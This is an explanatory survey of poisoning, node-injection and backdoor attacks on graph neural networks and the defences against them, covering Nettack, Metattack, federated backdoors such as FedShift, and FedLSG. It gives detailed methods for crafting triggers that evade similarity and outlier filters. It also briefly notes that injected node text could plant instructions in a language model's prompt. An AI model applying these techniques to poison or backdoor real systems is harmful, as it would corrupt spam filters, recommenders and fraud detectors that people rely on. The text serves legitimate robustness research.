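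Accounts with more contacts are harder to attack. If an account and its contacts have $n$ scores that average 0.8, adding $k$ contacts that score 0 lowers the average to $0.8n/(n+k)$, which is below 0.5 once $k$ exceeds $0.6n$. An attacker therefore needs two spammers to bring the average below 0.5 for an account with two contacts, and 61 for an account with 99.

The attacker can also change the account's result without linking to it. Most graph neural networks average at least twice, so the result also depends on the contacts of an account's contacts. If the account's two contacts in the example have no contacts besides it, and three spammers then link to each of them, the account's second average is again 0.48, though this takes six links instead of two.

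These examples only change the input to a finished filter, whereas false links added before training also affect what the model learns.

### Nettack and the single target

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack, an attack designed to make a model misclassify one chosen node. The attacker may change a limited number of links and features, either the target's own (a direct attack) or only those of other nodes, such as hijacked accounts (an influencer attack).

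To avoid retraining the model for each possible change, Nettack uses a simplified surrogate. It starts from a graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard graph neural network, with two rounds of averaging, and leaves out the nonlinear function between them:

$$Z=\operatorname{softmax}(\hat A^2XW)$$

$X$ contains the nodes' features and $W$ the learned parameters. $\hat A$ is a table of all links, including one from each node to itself, scaled by the number of links each node has. Squaring it gives the two rounds of averaging. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into class probabilities. The attacker trains $W$ once on the clean graph and then measures how far the best wrong class leads the right one for the target $v_0$:

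$$\mathcal L_s=\max_{c\ne c_{\text{old}}}[\hat A^2XW]_{v_0c}-[\hat A^2XW]_{v_0c_{\text{old}}}$$

A positive value means the surrogate misclassifies the target. Nettack computes this value for every permitted change, makes the change with the highest value and repeats until it has used up its budget. Because the surrogate is linear, a short formula gives the exact effect of adding or removing a link.

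Two rules are meant to keep the changes unnoticeable. One protects the degree distribution, where a node's degree is its number of links. In many networks, degrees roughly follow a power law, with many poorly connected nodes and a few very well-connected ones. Nettack fits such a law to the degrees before the attack, to those after it and to both sets combined, and compares the log-likelihoods $\ell$:

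$$\Lambda=2\left[\ell_{\text{before}}+\ell_{\text{after}}-\ell_{\text{combined}}\right]$$

The test permits a change only if $\Lambda$ stays below about 0.004. Two independent samples from the same power law would fail this test 95% of the time. The graphs before and after an attack pass much more easily because almost every node has the same degree in both.

The other rule is that Nettack can add only features that tend to occur alongside a node's existing ones. In the citation datasets, the nodes are papers and the features are the words in them. Under this rule, the words Nettack manipulated in papers on neural networks were ones like "probabilistic" and "bayesian", whereas they included "david" when the rule was not applied.

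Zügner and colleagues allowed each attack two more changes than the target had links. They then trained a new GCN on the altered graph. The table shows the percentage of targets that the new GCN still classified correctly.

| Attack | Cora-ML (2,810 papers) | Citeseer (2,110 papers) | PolBlogs (1,222 political blogs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90 | 88 | 93 |
| Random links from the target to other classes | 61 | 60 | 36 |
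| Nettack through five neighbours | 67 | 62 | 86 |
| Nettack on the target itself | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The direct attack almost always worked, while the influencer attack did less damage than adding random links to the target. Direct attacks also worked when the attacker knew only a tenth of the graph, but influencer attacks required knowing about three quarters of it. A column network, which combines neighbours' features differently, still classified 17% to 47% of the targets correctly after a direct attack.

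However, the budget is large for a paper with few links. If a paper has three links, the attacker can make five changes, enough for the false links to outnumber the real ones. These changes are hard to notice among the nearly 8,000 links of Cora-ML, but they greatly alter the paper's immediate neighborhood.

### Metattack and the whole graph

Metattack is an untargeted attack introduced in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019). It treats the graph's links as hyperparameters, which are settings that training leaves fixed, such as the step size. Developers can tune some hyperparameters by calculating how each one affects the loss at the end of training. Metattack does the same calculation for links, then changes them to increase the loss.

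Let $A$ be the table of links, with $a_{uv}=1$ if nodes $u$ and $v$ are linked and 0 otherwise. Each training step of size $\alpha$ changes the parameters $\theta$ in a way that depends on $A$, so the influence of the links builds up from step to step:

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dA}=\frac{d\theta_t}{dA}-\alpha\,\frac{d}{dA}\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t,A)$$

The attacker trains a surrogate for 100 steps and differentiates back through all of them. The result, called a meta-gradient, estimates how each link affects the trained model's loss $\mathcal L$ on the unlabelled nodes. The attacker doesn't know the true labels of those nodes, so the strongest version uses a model's predictions in their place. Each pair of nodes then gets a score:

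$$S(u,v)=(1-2a_{uv})\,\frac{d\mathcal L}{da_{uv}}$$

The factor in brackets is 1 for a missing link, which the attacker can only add, and −1 for an existing link, which the attacker can only remove. For example, adding a missing link with a derivative of 0.3 scores 0.3, and removing an existing link with a derivative of −0.5 scores 0.5, so Metattack would choose the removal. After each change, it trains the surrogate again and recomputes the scores. The scores are estimates because a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, and a link can't be partly added or removed.

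The table shows the percentage of nodes that models misclassified after training on graphs with 5% of their links changed. DICE, the random method, removes links within classes and adds links between them, and it has access to all the true labels.

| Model and dataset | No attack | DICE | Metattack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN, Cora-ML | 16.6 | 18.0 | 24.5 |
| GCN, Citeseer | 28.5 | 28.9 | 34.6 |
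| GCN, PolBlogs | 6.4 | 11.2 | 22.5 |
| Column network, Cora-ML | 17.3 | 18.0 | 20.3 |
| Column network, Citeseer | 28.3 | 29.1 | 32.2 |
| Column network, PolBlogs | 7.6 | 11.2 | 17.9 |

On Citeseer, both models became less accurate than a simple classifier that ignores links. But the attack depends on broad access. When the attacker knew only 30% of the nodes in Citeseer, changing 10% of the links raised the GCN's error rate from 28.5% to just 28.7%.

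The damage happens mainly during training. Zügner and Günnemann changed a quarter of the links in Cora-ML, then tested the parameters learned from each version of the graph on both versions. Parameters learned on the clean graph classified 85% of nodes correctly on that graph and 83% on the poisoned one. Parameters learned on the poisoned graph classified only about half the nodes correctly, even on the clean graph. An operator who discovered the false links after training would therefore have to remove them and retrain the model.

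### Why the changes gather around labelled nodes

About 80% of Metattack's changes on Cora-ML added links, mostly between nodes of different classes. Yoon, In and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective*, found that its changes also mostly involved pairs of one labelled and one unlabelled node. They labelled 10% of the nodes in Citeseer and let Metattack change 5% of the links. On average, 177.5 of the changes added or removed a link between a labelled and an unlabelled node, 4.5 involved two labelled nodes, and only 0.5 involved two unlabelled nodes, although about 81% of all possible pairs consist of two unlabelled nodes.

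The changes are spread unevenly because the surrogate's training loss covers only labelled nodes. In a model with two rounds of averaging, a link between two unlabelled nodes affects that loss only if at least one of them is next to a labelled node, and even then only indirectly. Most such links therefore have no effect on the surrogate's training, so the part of the meta-gradient that comes from training is zero for them. When Yoon and colleagues removed that part by keeping the surrogate's parameters fixed, the changes spread out more evenly, but the attack became much weaker.

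Their own attack, Metacon, keeps the training part and adds a loss for the unlabelled nodes. It makes a randomly altered copy of the graph and trains the surrogate to give each node similar predictions in both versions, and different nodes different predictions. For an unlabelled node $u$, this contrastive loss is

$$\log\left(1+\sum_{k\ne u}\frac{e^{s(p_u,\hat p_k)}+e^{s(\hat p_u,\hat p_k)}}{e^{s(p_u,\hat p_u)}}\right)$$

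where $p_u$ and $\hat p_u$ are the predicted class probabilities in the original and the copy, and $s$ is cosine similarity. Links between unlabelled nodes now affect the surrogate's training, so Metacon chooses them more often. Comparing all pairs of nodes took 22.4 gigabytes of memory on Cora, compared with 5.5 for Metattack. A cheaper version of the loss needed 6.3 and worked about as well.

| GCN accuracy with 5% of links changed | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs | Cora-ML |
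| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 83.6 | 73.9 | 95.0 | 85.3 |
| Metattack | 76.9 | 65.9 | 76.6 | 76.4 |
| Metacon, cheaper version | 75.3 | 63.9 | 75.2 | 75.7 |

The improvement is only 0.7 to 2 points, and repeated runs typically varied by about one point. Yoon and colleagues argue that Metattack is suboptimal because it neglects most of the graph. Their results also suggest that this weakens the attack only slightly, presumably because an attacker can do the most damage per change by altering links near labelled nodes.

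### Fake nodes, fake accounts and false statements

Metattack assumes that the attacker can add or remove links anywhere. In a citation network, this would mean rewriting the reference lists of other people's papers. It is usually far easier to create new nodes and link them to existing ones, which researchers call node injection or graph injection. The attacker also chooses the new nodes' features. In the opening example, the attacker needed two accounts that scored 0, and anyone who can register accounts can create as many as needed. (A group of injected nodes can also serve as the trigger for a backdoor.)

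An attacker who only tries to maximise damage gives the targets neighbours that are as unlike them as possible. This makes the attack easy to stop in graphs with strong homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to resemble each other, because a defence can ignore links between dissimilar nodes. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) therefore measures how closely each node resembles its neighbours and limits how far the attack may shift the distribution of these values. The attack's objective includes a penalty for dissimilar links, so the attacker accepts less damage in theory to create links that the defence will keep.

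Recommender systems are a natural target for injection. A shop's customers and products form a graph in which each purchase or rating is a link. An attacker can't edit other customers' purchases but can open accounts. Suppose the shop estimates a customer's interest in a lamp from other accounts that bought the same tent and stove. If 2 of 20 such accounts also bought the lamp, the estimate is 10%. Fifteen fake accounts that buy all three products raise it to 17/35, or 49%, without changing the customer's account or any genuine purchase. Fake ratings can push a competitor's product down in the same way. Zügner and colleagues point out that fraudsters already manipulate online reviews and product websites.

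The fake accounts buy the tent and the stove because they have to resemble the customers the attacker wants to reach. This costs money if the system counts only confirmed purchases, but very little if it counts clicks. Buying the same three products fifteen times would look suspicious, so the attacker also has to add some unrelated purchases.

In a knowledge graph, nodes represent things such as drugs and diseases, and each link is a statement, such as "this drug treats that disease". Models use the known statements to predict missing ones. One common type of model gives each thing a position and each relation a displacement, and adjusts them so that the drug's position plus the displacement for "treats" lands near the disease. Suppose two true statements each place a drug at position 1, and an attacker adds a false one that places it at 4. If the model minimises squared error and everything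 else stays fixed, the drug ends up at 2, and predictions about its other properties shift as well. With 20 true statements, the drug would move only to about 1.14. Entries with few true statements are therefore the easiest to corrupt.

The attacker can insert such statements by editing a public database or by publishing them on web pages from which software extracts facts. Removing true statements is harder, because other people have to accept the deletion and the same fact may appear in many sources. Attacks that mainly add links are therefore more relevant here than attacks that need to delete them.

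An attacker can also change the text attached to a node. Nettack can add or remove single words in a node's features, but many newer systems use a language model to turn each node's text into a long list of numbers. The attacker can't set those numbers one by one and has to find a text that produces a useful combination. This is harder, and the text also has to look normal to readers. Other systems put the text of neighbouring nodes directly into a language model's prompt. A false link then adds an unrelated node's text to the prompt, and that text could include instructions to the model.

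### Attacks on large graphs

Metattack scores every pair of nodes. Cora-ML has about 3.9 million pairs, while a graph of 169,343 papers has 14.3 billion. Storing one four-byte number for each pair in the larger graph would take 57 gigabytes, not counting the memory needed to differentiate through training.

In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran seven targeted attacks in more than 453,000 experiments. Only three of the attacks finished within 120 hours on the graph of 169,343 papers. SGA searches only a small subgraph around the target, and PR-BCD considers a random block of possible links at a time. The third, a naive baseline that Ngo and colleagues devised, chooses links using only nodes' degrees and features.

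By changing one link before training, SGA made a GCN misclassify 37% of targets that the model had previously classified correctly. Changing five links raised this to 59%. PR-BCD and the naive method each reached 39% with five links. A large graph thus does not protect individual nodes, since an attacker only needs to examine the target's surroundings.

Untargeted attacks are harder because they need more changes as the graph grows. Yoon and colleagues attacked a graph of 231,443 Reddit posts by splitting it into pieces of up to 3,000 nodes. They changed about 5,800 links, or 0.05% of the total. Accuracy fell from 95.17% to 95.04% with Metattack and to 94.94% with Metacon.

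An attack's success depends more on the target node's degree than on the size of the graph. When Ngo and colleagues allowed attackers to change at most five links, attacks on the best-connected nodes of three citation datasets succeeded only 5% to 28% of the time, even without a defence. Nettack did much better in the tests by Zügner and colleagues, leaving only 5% of targets with 100 or more links correctly classified, because it could change more than 100 links for each of those targets. Ngo and colleagues conclude that standard evaluations exaggerate the danger, because those evaluations include few well-connected targets and real networks often have much higher degrees than Cora.

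### Defences under attacks designed for them

Many defences rely on a trait that false links share. Jaccard-GCN removes links between nodes with dissimilar features before training. GNNGuard applies a similar filter inside the network at each round of averaging. SVD-GCN replaces the table of links with a version that keeps only its broad patterns, because Nettack's changes mostly affect the fine detail. Soft-Median-GDC replaces the average over neighbours with something closer to a median, much like the robust aggregation rules in federated learning.

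Researchers usually test such defences with links chosen to attack an undefended GCN, as in *Uncertainty-Matching Graph Neural Networks to Defend Against Poisoning Attacks* (Shanthamallu, Thiagarajan and Spanias, 2020). Its defence, UM-GNN, trains a graph model together with a second model that uses only the nodes' features. The second model learns from the graph model's predictions, with more weight on the confident ones. (The published formula for the weights favours uncertain predictions instead, probably because of a sign error.) The second model makes the final predictions without using the graph, so false links added after training can't affect them. Against Metattack, UM-GNN was 3 to 5 points more accurate than other models. However, an attacker who knew about the second model could try to find links that make the graph model confidently wrong.

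Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, sorted 49 published defences into types, picked seven and designed adaptive attacks for each, assuming an attacker with full knowledge of the model, the data and the defence. Against a filter, the attacker considers only links that will pass it. Against SVD-GCN, the attacker favours links that fit the graph's broad patterns, which are often links to well-connected nodes. A first working attack took about half an hour to develop for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN.

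Mujkanovic and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of changed links to summarise robustness in one number. For untargeted attacks, they measured the area between this curve and the accuracy of a model that ignores links, up to the point where ignoring links gives higher accuracy. The adaptive attacks reduced the robustness scores by 40% on average. Almost half the defences did worse than an ordinary GCN, and most others did about as well. SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML dropped below 24% with 2% of links changed. GRAND, which trains on randomly altered features, and Soft-Median-GDC kept some of their advantage in some tests.

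How well GNNGuard works depends on the attack. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, which leaves out fully adaptive attacks, it was the best defence on citation graphs. When Nettack changed one link, it succeeded against 33.5% of targets in Cora with an ordinary GCN and 7.5% with GNNGuard. But Mujkanovic and colleagues found that removing links was especially effective against GNNGuard, probably because a defence that filters out false links can't restore missing ones.

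Ngo and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that neither side normally knows the other's methods. Mujkanovic and colleagues also accept that a real attacker is unlikely to know everything. But an attacker needs much less than complete knowledge to get past a filter based on similarity. An attacker who only guesses that such a filter exists can start choosing links between similar nodes.

The benchmark's results suggest that the usual attacks are a weak test. Against defended models on citation graphs, the naive method did the most damage in 18 of 45 poisoning settings, ahead of attacks that use gradients and surrogates. Those attacks optimise against an undefended model, so they lose much of their advantage when the victim has a defence. A perfect result can also be misleading. On Chameleon, a dataset in which most links join nodes of different classes, GNNGuard removed every link,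 so no attack on the links could succeed, but the model was no longer using the graph.

Even a strong adaptive attack can only show that a defence fails. If the attack does not succeed, a better one might, and only a certificate can rule that out.

### Do small changes go unnoticed?

People can't judge by eye whether a graph with thousands of links still looks the same after it has been altered, as they can with a photograph. Researchers therefore rely on substitutes, such as a limit on the number of changes or a test of the degree distribution. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) shows that an attacker could rewire the entire graph without changing the degree distribution. Replacing the links A–B and C–D with A–D and C–B leaves every node with the same degree, and the attacker can repeat this step across the graph. Zügner and Günnemann report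 that the test hardly restricts Metattack either.

A limit on the number of changes has a different flaw, because a few changes can outweigh all the evidence from a poorly connected node's original links. Suppose a graph has two classes of equal size, and links within a class are four times as likely as links between classes. Judging by links alone, a node with three links to class A and none to class B is 4³ = 64 times as likely to belong to A. After an attacker adds five links to class B, which Nettack's usual budget permits, the links favour B by 4² = 16 to 1, so B is the correct prediction for a model given the altered graph.

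Gosch and colleagues tested this on artificial graphs, where they could calculate the most likely class exactly. For most nodes, a large share of the changes allowed by standard budgets also changed the most likely class. Every graph neural network they tested often kept its original prediction even when the most likely class had changed, which they call over-robustness. Part of the robustness reported in earlier studies was therefore over-robustness. They attacked the models after training, but poisoning studies use the same kinds of budgets.

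This matters more to the researcher than to the victim. A legitimate account remains legitimate however many spammers link to it, so blocking it is still an error. But the error doesn't show that the model is unusually fragile, because any model that relied on the same links would probably make it too. The remedy here is to verify the links or give more weight to the account's own features.

Measuring homophily is a more relevant check because it compares each node with its neighbours, but it can also miss attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) tests an attack that adds real users from other graphs instead of inventing fake ones. The targets are graph transformers, which use attention, a learned weighting, to combine information from different nodes. The attack barely changed the measured homophily, and no altered test graph scored lower than the graphs in the training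 set, so a simple threshold would have caught none of them.

Changes can also be small overall but concentrated in one place. Zügner and Günnemann compared the links that Metattack added with ordinary ones and found no clear difference in the degrees of the nodes they joined, in how far apart those nodes had been, or in how central the links were. But when 5% of all links in Citeseer were changed, Yoon and colleagues counted 177.5 changes between labelled and unlabelled nodes. The clean graph had only about 610 such links, so this part of the graph changed by 29%. The operator knows which nodes have labels and could check this part first.

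## Hidden triggers in graphs, including graphs split between parties

Nettack and similar attacks need a new search for each target node. With a backdoor, the attacker does most of the work before training and can later change the prediction for any node or graph by adding a trigger to it.

A graph trigger is either a small subgraph (a few nodes with particular links and often particular features) or a pattern in the features of existing nodes. Suppose an attacker registers 150 fake accounts, links them in groups of three, attaches each group to one of 50 ordinary accounts and gets those 50 labelled as legitimate. A spam filter trained on this graph may learn to treat such a group as a sign of legitimacy. The attacker can then protect a spam account by attaching another such group to it. False labels can be easy to supply, because labels on social networks often come from user reports, as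 Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*.

### Fixed triggers and tailored triggers

*Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first such attack, which targets models that label whole graphs. In its Twitter data, each graph contains one user, the accounts that follow or are followed by that user, and the links among them, and is labeled by whether the user is fake. The attacker generates one random subgraph with $t$ nodes and chooses some of the training graphs to alter. In each of these, the attacker picks $t$ nodes at random, replaces the links among them with those of the subgraph, and gives the graph the target label.

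With a trigger 30% as large as the average graph, the attack succeeded on 90% of the Twitter test graphs and lowered clean accuracy by 3 points. This is a large trigger, since the average graph has 63 nodes and the attacker must rearrange the links among about 19 of them. Random subgraphs worked better as triggers than ones designed to resemble natural networks. An unusual pattern is easier for a model to learn and for a defender to find.

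A fixed trigger leaves the same pattern in every poisoned example, whatever the surrounding graph looks like. In *Graph Backdoor*, Xi, Pang and colleagues (2020) therefore trained a neural network to design a separate trigger for each location. Their attack, GTA, generates the trigger's links and features from those around the chosen location.

Tailored triggers need fewer poisoned examples than fixed ones. Dai and colleagues attached three-node triggers to papers in OGB-arxiv, a citation graph of 169,343 papers. With 80 poisoned papers, GTA, which tailors its triggers, succeeded 37% of the time, while two versions of the fixed trigger succeeded less than 0.1% of the time. With 2,400 poisoned papers, GTA's success rate rose to 95%, and the fixed triggers reached 76% and 86%.

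### Triggers that resemble their surroundings

GTA's triggers are easy to remove because GTA doesn't make the trigger nodes similar to the nodes they attach to. When Dai and colleagues deleted the 10% of links that joined the least similar nodes, GTA's success rate fell from 94.8% to 1.4%, while clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

Their own attack, UGBA, trains its generator to satisfy

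$$\min_{(u,v)\in E_B}\cos(x_u,x_v)\ \ge\ T$$

where $E_B$ contains the links inside the trigger and the link to the target, $x_u$ and $x_v$ are the features of the linked nodes, and $T$ is a similarity threshold. UGBA also selects which nodes to poison. It groups nodes with similar representations and prefers those near the centre of a group that have few links, because a false label on a well-connected node would affect many neighbours and might lower accuracy noticeably. With 160 poisoned papers in OGB-arxiv, UGBA succeeded 97% of the time without a defence and 93% after the deletion of dissimilar links. It also succeeded 97% of the time against GNNGuard, which relies on similarity too.

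Cosine similarity compares the direction of two lists of features but not their size. A trigger node with features (10, 20) has the maximum cosine similarity to a target with features (1, 2), yet it contributes ten times as much to an average. In *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that UGBA exploits this by producing triggers with unusually large features. To remove these triggers, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and rebuilds it, and discarded the 3% of nodes that it rebuilt worst. The success rates of GTA and UGBA fell to zero on all four datasets.

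The DPGBA attack trains its trigger generator against a detector that is trained to distinguish trigger nodes from real ones. Only typical real nodes are used to train the detector, because real data also contains outliers and the generator could otherwise evade detection by imitating them. Ordinary-looking triggers are harder for the victim model to learn, so the generator is also trained to give all poisoned nodes similar internal representations, close to those of the target class. DPGBA's success rate stayed above 90% under outlier detection, but on OGB-arxiv the attacker poisoned 565 nodes.

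*Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that on some data, an attacker needs to change only the features of existing nodes, which leaves no false links to delete. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025) builds its triggers from representative subgraphs of the training data. These triggers are meant to work across different ways of training a model.

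### Opt-GDBA and a different trigger for each client

In federated graph learning, each client may hold many separate graphs, such as a bank's customer transaction networks, or part of one large graph. Few studies have examined backdoors in either setting. *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites only one earlier attack study. In that attack, each malicious client inserted its own random subgraph at a random place, much as each attacker in a distributed attack on an image model adds one piece of a trigger.

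The Opt-GDBA attack learns both where to put the trigger and what shape to give it. For each training graph, a malicious client multiplies two importance scores for every node, one based on links and one on features, and places the trigger on the highest-scoring nodes. The number of trigger nodes is either fixed or chosen separately for each graph, up to a limit of five. Two further networks then set the links and features of these nodes. This calculation uses the client's index number, so different clients produce different triggers. In every round, the client trains its model on the poisoned graphs and then adjusts the trigger generator to make that model predict the target label more often.

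At test time, the attacker finds the important nodes in a new graph and links all of them to each other. The attacker uses this fully connected pattern in place of the clients' combined triggers. It worked better than any single client's trigger, although the clients had not trained on it.

The main tests used 40 clients, or 20 for the smallest dataset. A fifth were malicious, and each poisoned half of its graphs. The server used plain averaging. Across six datasets, including molecules, proteins and Bitcoin transactions, Opt-GDBA succeeded 86% to 99% of the time when it chose the trigger size for each graph. Random triggers that differed between clients succeeded 40% to 63% of the time. Clean accuracy fell by at most 3 points. On the Bitcoin data, with triggers of four nodes, success fell from 99% to 81% when the trigger's location was random, 77% when its shape was random and 63% when both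 were.

Yang and colleagues also conclude that different random triggers work better than one shared random trigger, which succeeded 33% to 57% of the time. But they kept the total number of trigger links across clients the same for both attacks. The shared trigger had six links and each separate trigger had four, so by their formula only two thirds as many malicious clients used the shared trigger. Lian and colleagues found a similar problem in the image studies, where most of the apparent benefit of splitting the trigger came from having more attackers.

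Another 200 rounds of clean training lowered the success rate by at most 8 percentage points for triggers of three or four nodes. Five-node triggers were less durable, and with 30% malicious clients their success rate fell from 91–96% to 60–77%. The argument that ordinary defences fail rests on these results and on a comparison of the graphs' structure before and after poisoning, neither of which involves inspecting the clients' updates. Yang and colleagues also propose a certified defence.

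### Hide and Find

*Hide and Find* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FedShift, an attack that combines mild poisoning before federated training with a search for effective inputs afterwards.

In the first stage, each malicious client trains a classifier on its own graphs, then trains a generator that slightly changes the features of some nodes. It picks nodes whose neighbours are densely linked to each other. The generator minimises

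$$\lambda_1\bigl(1-\cos(v_p,c)\bigr)+\lambda_2L_{\text{homo}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{true}}$$

where $v_p$ is the classifier's representation of the altered graph and $c$ is the centre of the nearest cluster of target-class graphs. $L_{\text{homo}}$ penalises links between dissimilar nodes, and $L_{\text{true}}$ penalises any loss of confidence in the correct label. The altered graph thus moves towards the target class but should stay on the correct side of the boundary. Its links and label don't change.

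The second stage begins after federated training, when the attacker, like every client, has the final joint model. The attacker keeps the model's parameters fixed and trains the generator further, this time to make the model predict the target class. The final input combines the changes found by several malicious clients.

An ordinary backdoor requires mislabelled graphs, which pull the malicious client's update towards a rule that honest data doesn't support. FedShift uses correctly labelled graphs that are only slightly unusual, so the update should resemble one from an honest client with similar data. The step that produces the errors happens after the last update, so the server has no further updates to inspect. This argument is plausible, but Liu, Li and colleagues support it by testing the attack against defences rather than by comparing the updates directly.

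The main tests used four malicious clients, or two for the DD dataset, and adding honest clients lowered the malicious share. The attackers poisoned 10% of their graphs and 10% of the feature dimensions. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. "Search only" is NI-GDBA, an earlier attack that poisons nothing and searches the finished model from scratch.

| Dataset | Opt-GDBA, 20% malicious | Opt-GDBA, 5% | Search only, 20% | Search only, 5% | FedShift, 20% | FedShift, 10% | FedShift, 5% |
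| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DD (proteins) | 3 | 9 | 59 | 71 | 88 | 86 | 85 |
| NCI109 (compounds) | 84 | 33 | 66 | 65 | 98 | 96 | 95 |
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | 56 | 8 | 12 | 95 | 99 | 97 | 95 |
| FRANKENSTEIN (molecules) | 85 | 25 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Eth-Phish&Hack (Ethereum accounts) | 16 | 4 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Gossipcop (spread of news stories) | 94 | 36 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

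On the last three datasets, an attacker needs no poisoning, because searching the finished model works almost every time. Poisoning raises success mainly on the first three. The 95% success rate reported for search alone on Mutagenicity may be a copying error, since all three reported measures match FedShift's exactly. Poisoning also gives the search a better starting point, so FedShift needed 90% to 98% fewer passes to match the success rate of a search from scratch.

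Opt-GDBA does far worse here than in its original tests, where it reached 86% on DD. One likely reason is that its attackers poisoned a tenth of their graphs instead of half. FedShift's figures also vary between tests. In another test, of its components, with the same poisoning budget, the full attack succeeded only 69% of the time on NCI109 and 67% on Mutagenicity.

For tests under defences, Liu, Li and colleagues report only a score that combines the attack success rate $s$ with clean accuracy $a$:

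$$\text{score}=s\,a^{s}$$

An attack that always works on a model with 61% accuracy therefore scores 0.61. With 10% of clients malicious, FedShift scored 0.45 to 0.78 under Krum and Bulyan, which the paper presents as evidence that the attack evades these defences. But the search-only attack, which gives the server no poison to filter, scored at most 0.04 less on every dataset. Most of FedShift's success under these rules therefore probably came from the search, which no aggregation rule can block.

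### FedLSG, a defence that describes links in words

*FedLSG* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to help judge which links and clients are suspicious. In its setting, 20 clients each hold part of one graph and jointly train a model to classify the graph's nodes.

Each client first scores its links with fixed rules, such as whether a link joins dissimilar nodes or crosses between communities. Software turns the most suspicious cases into short descriptions, for example that two nodes share few neighbours. A small model on the client, which learns from a larger language model on the server, reads the descriptions and gives each link a second score. The client combines the two scores into a risk $\tilde r_{uv}$ and reduces the link's weight $s_{uv}$ in the graph model:

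$$\tilde s_{uv}=s_{uv}\,(1-\kappa\,\tilde r_{uv})$$

$\kappa$ sets how strongly risk lowers the weight, so a wrongly suspected link loses influence but stays in the graph. The server's language model also receives a summary of each client's behaviour, including how far its parameters differ from the joint model's. Clients with low trust scores count for less in the average.

Zhou and colleagues tested FedLSG on UGBA, DPGBA and the fixed trigger of Zhang, Jia and colleagues, with 60% of clients attacked in every round. The table shows attack success rates in per cent for the two stronger attacks.

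| Attack and dataset | No defence | Deleting dissimilar links | Outlier detection | FedLSG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UGBA, Citeseer | 99.7 | 55.9 | 40.6 | 2.8 |
| UGBA, Pubmed | 94.2 | 89.8 | 80.7 | 32.3 |
| UGBA, Flickr | 83.3 | 54.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| UGBA, OGB-arxiv | 99.5 | 89.0 | 73.5 | 0.4 |
| DPGBA, Citeseer | 92.4 | 82.6 | 91.9 | 5.6 |
| DPGBA, Pubmed | 93.5 | 46.3 | 42.0 | 7.6 |
| DPGBA, Flickr | 87.2 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 4.5 |
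| DPGBA, OGB-arxiv | 95.4 | 60.1 | 47.6 | 30.2 |

FedLSG lowered clean accuracy by at most about one point. It reduced the fixed trigger's success rate from about 50% to almost zero on the two smaller datasets. On the two larger datasets, that trigger never worked, even without a defence. When UGBA and DPGBA optimised their triggers against the complete defence, their success rates rose only slightly.

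The results in the middle columns partly contradict the earlier studies. Outlier detection stopped UGBA completely in the tests by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, but here UGBA often still worked. DPGBA, which was designed to pass that check, was less than half as successful on three datasets when the check was used. This may be because each client now has to recognise outliers from its own part of the graph.

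In a test with 50 clients, FedLSG kept attack success low even when all 50 were under attack. Trust scores can't explain this, because there were no honest clients left to favour, so the weakening of suspicious links must account for much of the protection. Zhou and colleagues assume that attackers can change a client's data but not its training. An attacker with full control of a client could skip the weakening step, because it runs on the client's own machine. In the published algorithm, clients also compute and upload their own trust weights, which a malicious client could falsify.

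The tests did not include Opt-GDBA or FedShift, which both target whole-graph classification. FedShift would be an especially useful test because it adds no links for FedLSG to weaken.

### False events in a model's memory

Many graphs are records of events, such as payments between accounts. Models for such data often keep a memory for each node, a list of numbers that summarises its past. When nodes $u$ and $v$ interact at time $t$, a typical model updates the memory $s_u$ as follows:

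$$s_u(t)=\operatorname{mem}\bigl(s_u(t^-),\,m_u(t)\bigr)$$

Here $s_u(t^-)$ is $u$'s memory just before the event, and the message $m_u(t)$ contains both nodes' memories and the time since $u$ was last active. The model updates $v$'s memory in the same way, so a false payment changes two memories, and later genuine payments can carry its effect to other accounts.

Lee, Lee and Shin (*Spear and Shield*, 2023) poison such records before training to make models worse at predicting future interactions. Their attack, T-SPEAR, uses a surrogate model to find pairs of nodes that are unlikely to interact and adds false events between them. To hide these events, it limits their number in total and per node, follows the usual timing of events, and uses only recently active nodes. It did more damage than five simpler attacks and also worked on models other than the surrogate. T-SPEAR assumes the attacker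 can see the whole record, while *LoReTTA* (2025) assumes access to only the training part but lets the attacker delete real events as well.

The effect of a false event on a node's memory normally fades as new events update it. But if an attacker could push the memory into a state where it moves only 0.1% of the way towards each new event, 98% of a false value would remain after 20 events, compared with 12% if it moved 10% each time. *MemFreezing* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses fake nodes or links to create such a "frozen state", which can then spread to neighbours. When defences were used, the effects of earlier attacks soon faded, while this one lowered accuracy by about 10% over time, according to the *MemFreezing* slides. The attack corrupts the model's memory of nodes rather than its parameters, so it is not poisoning in the strict sense, but it shows how the effects of a false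 event can outlast the attack.

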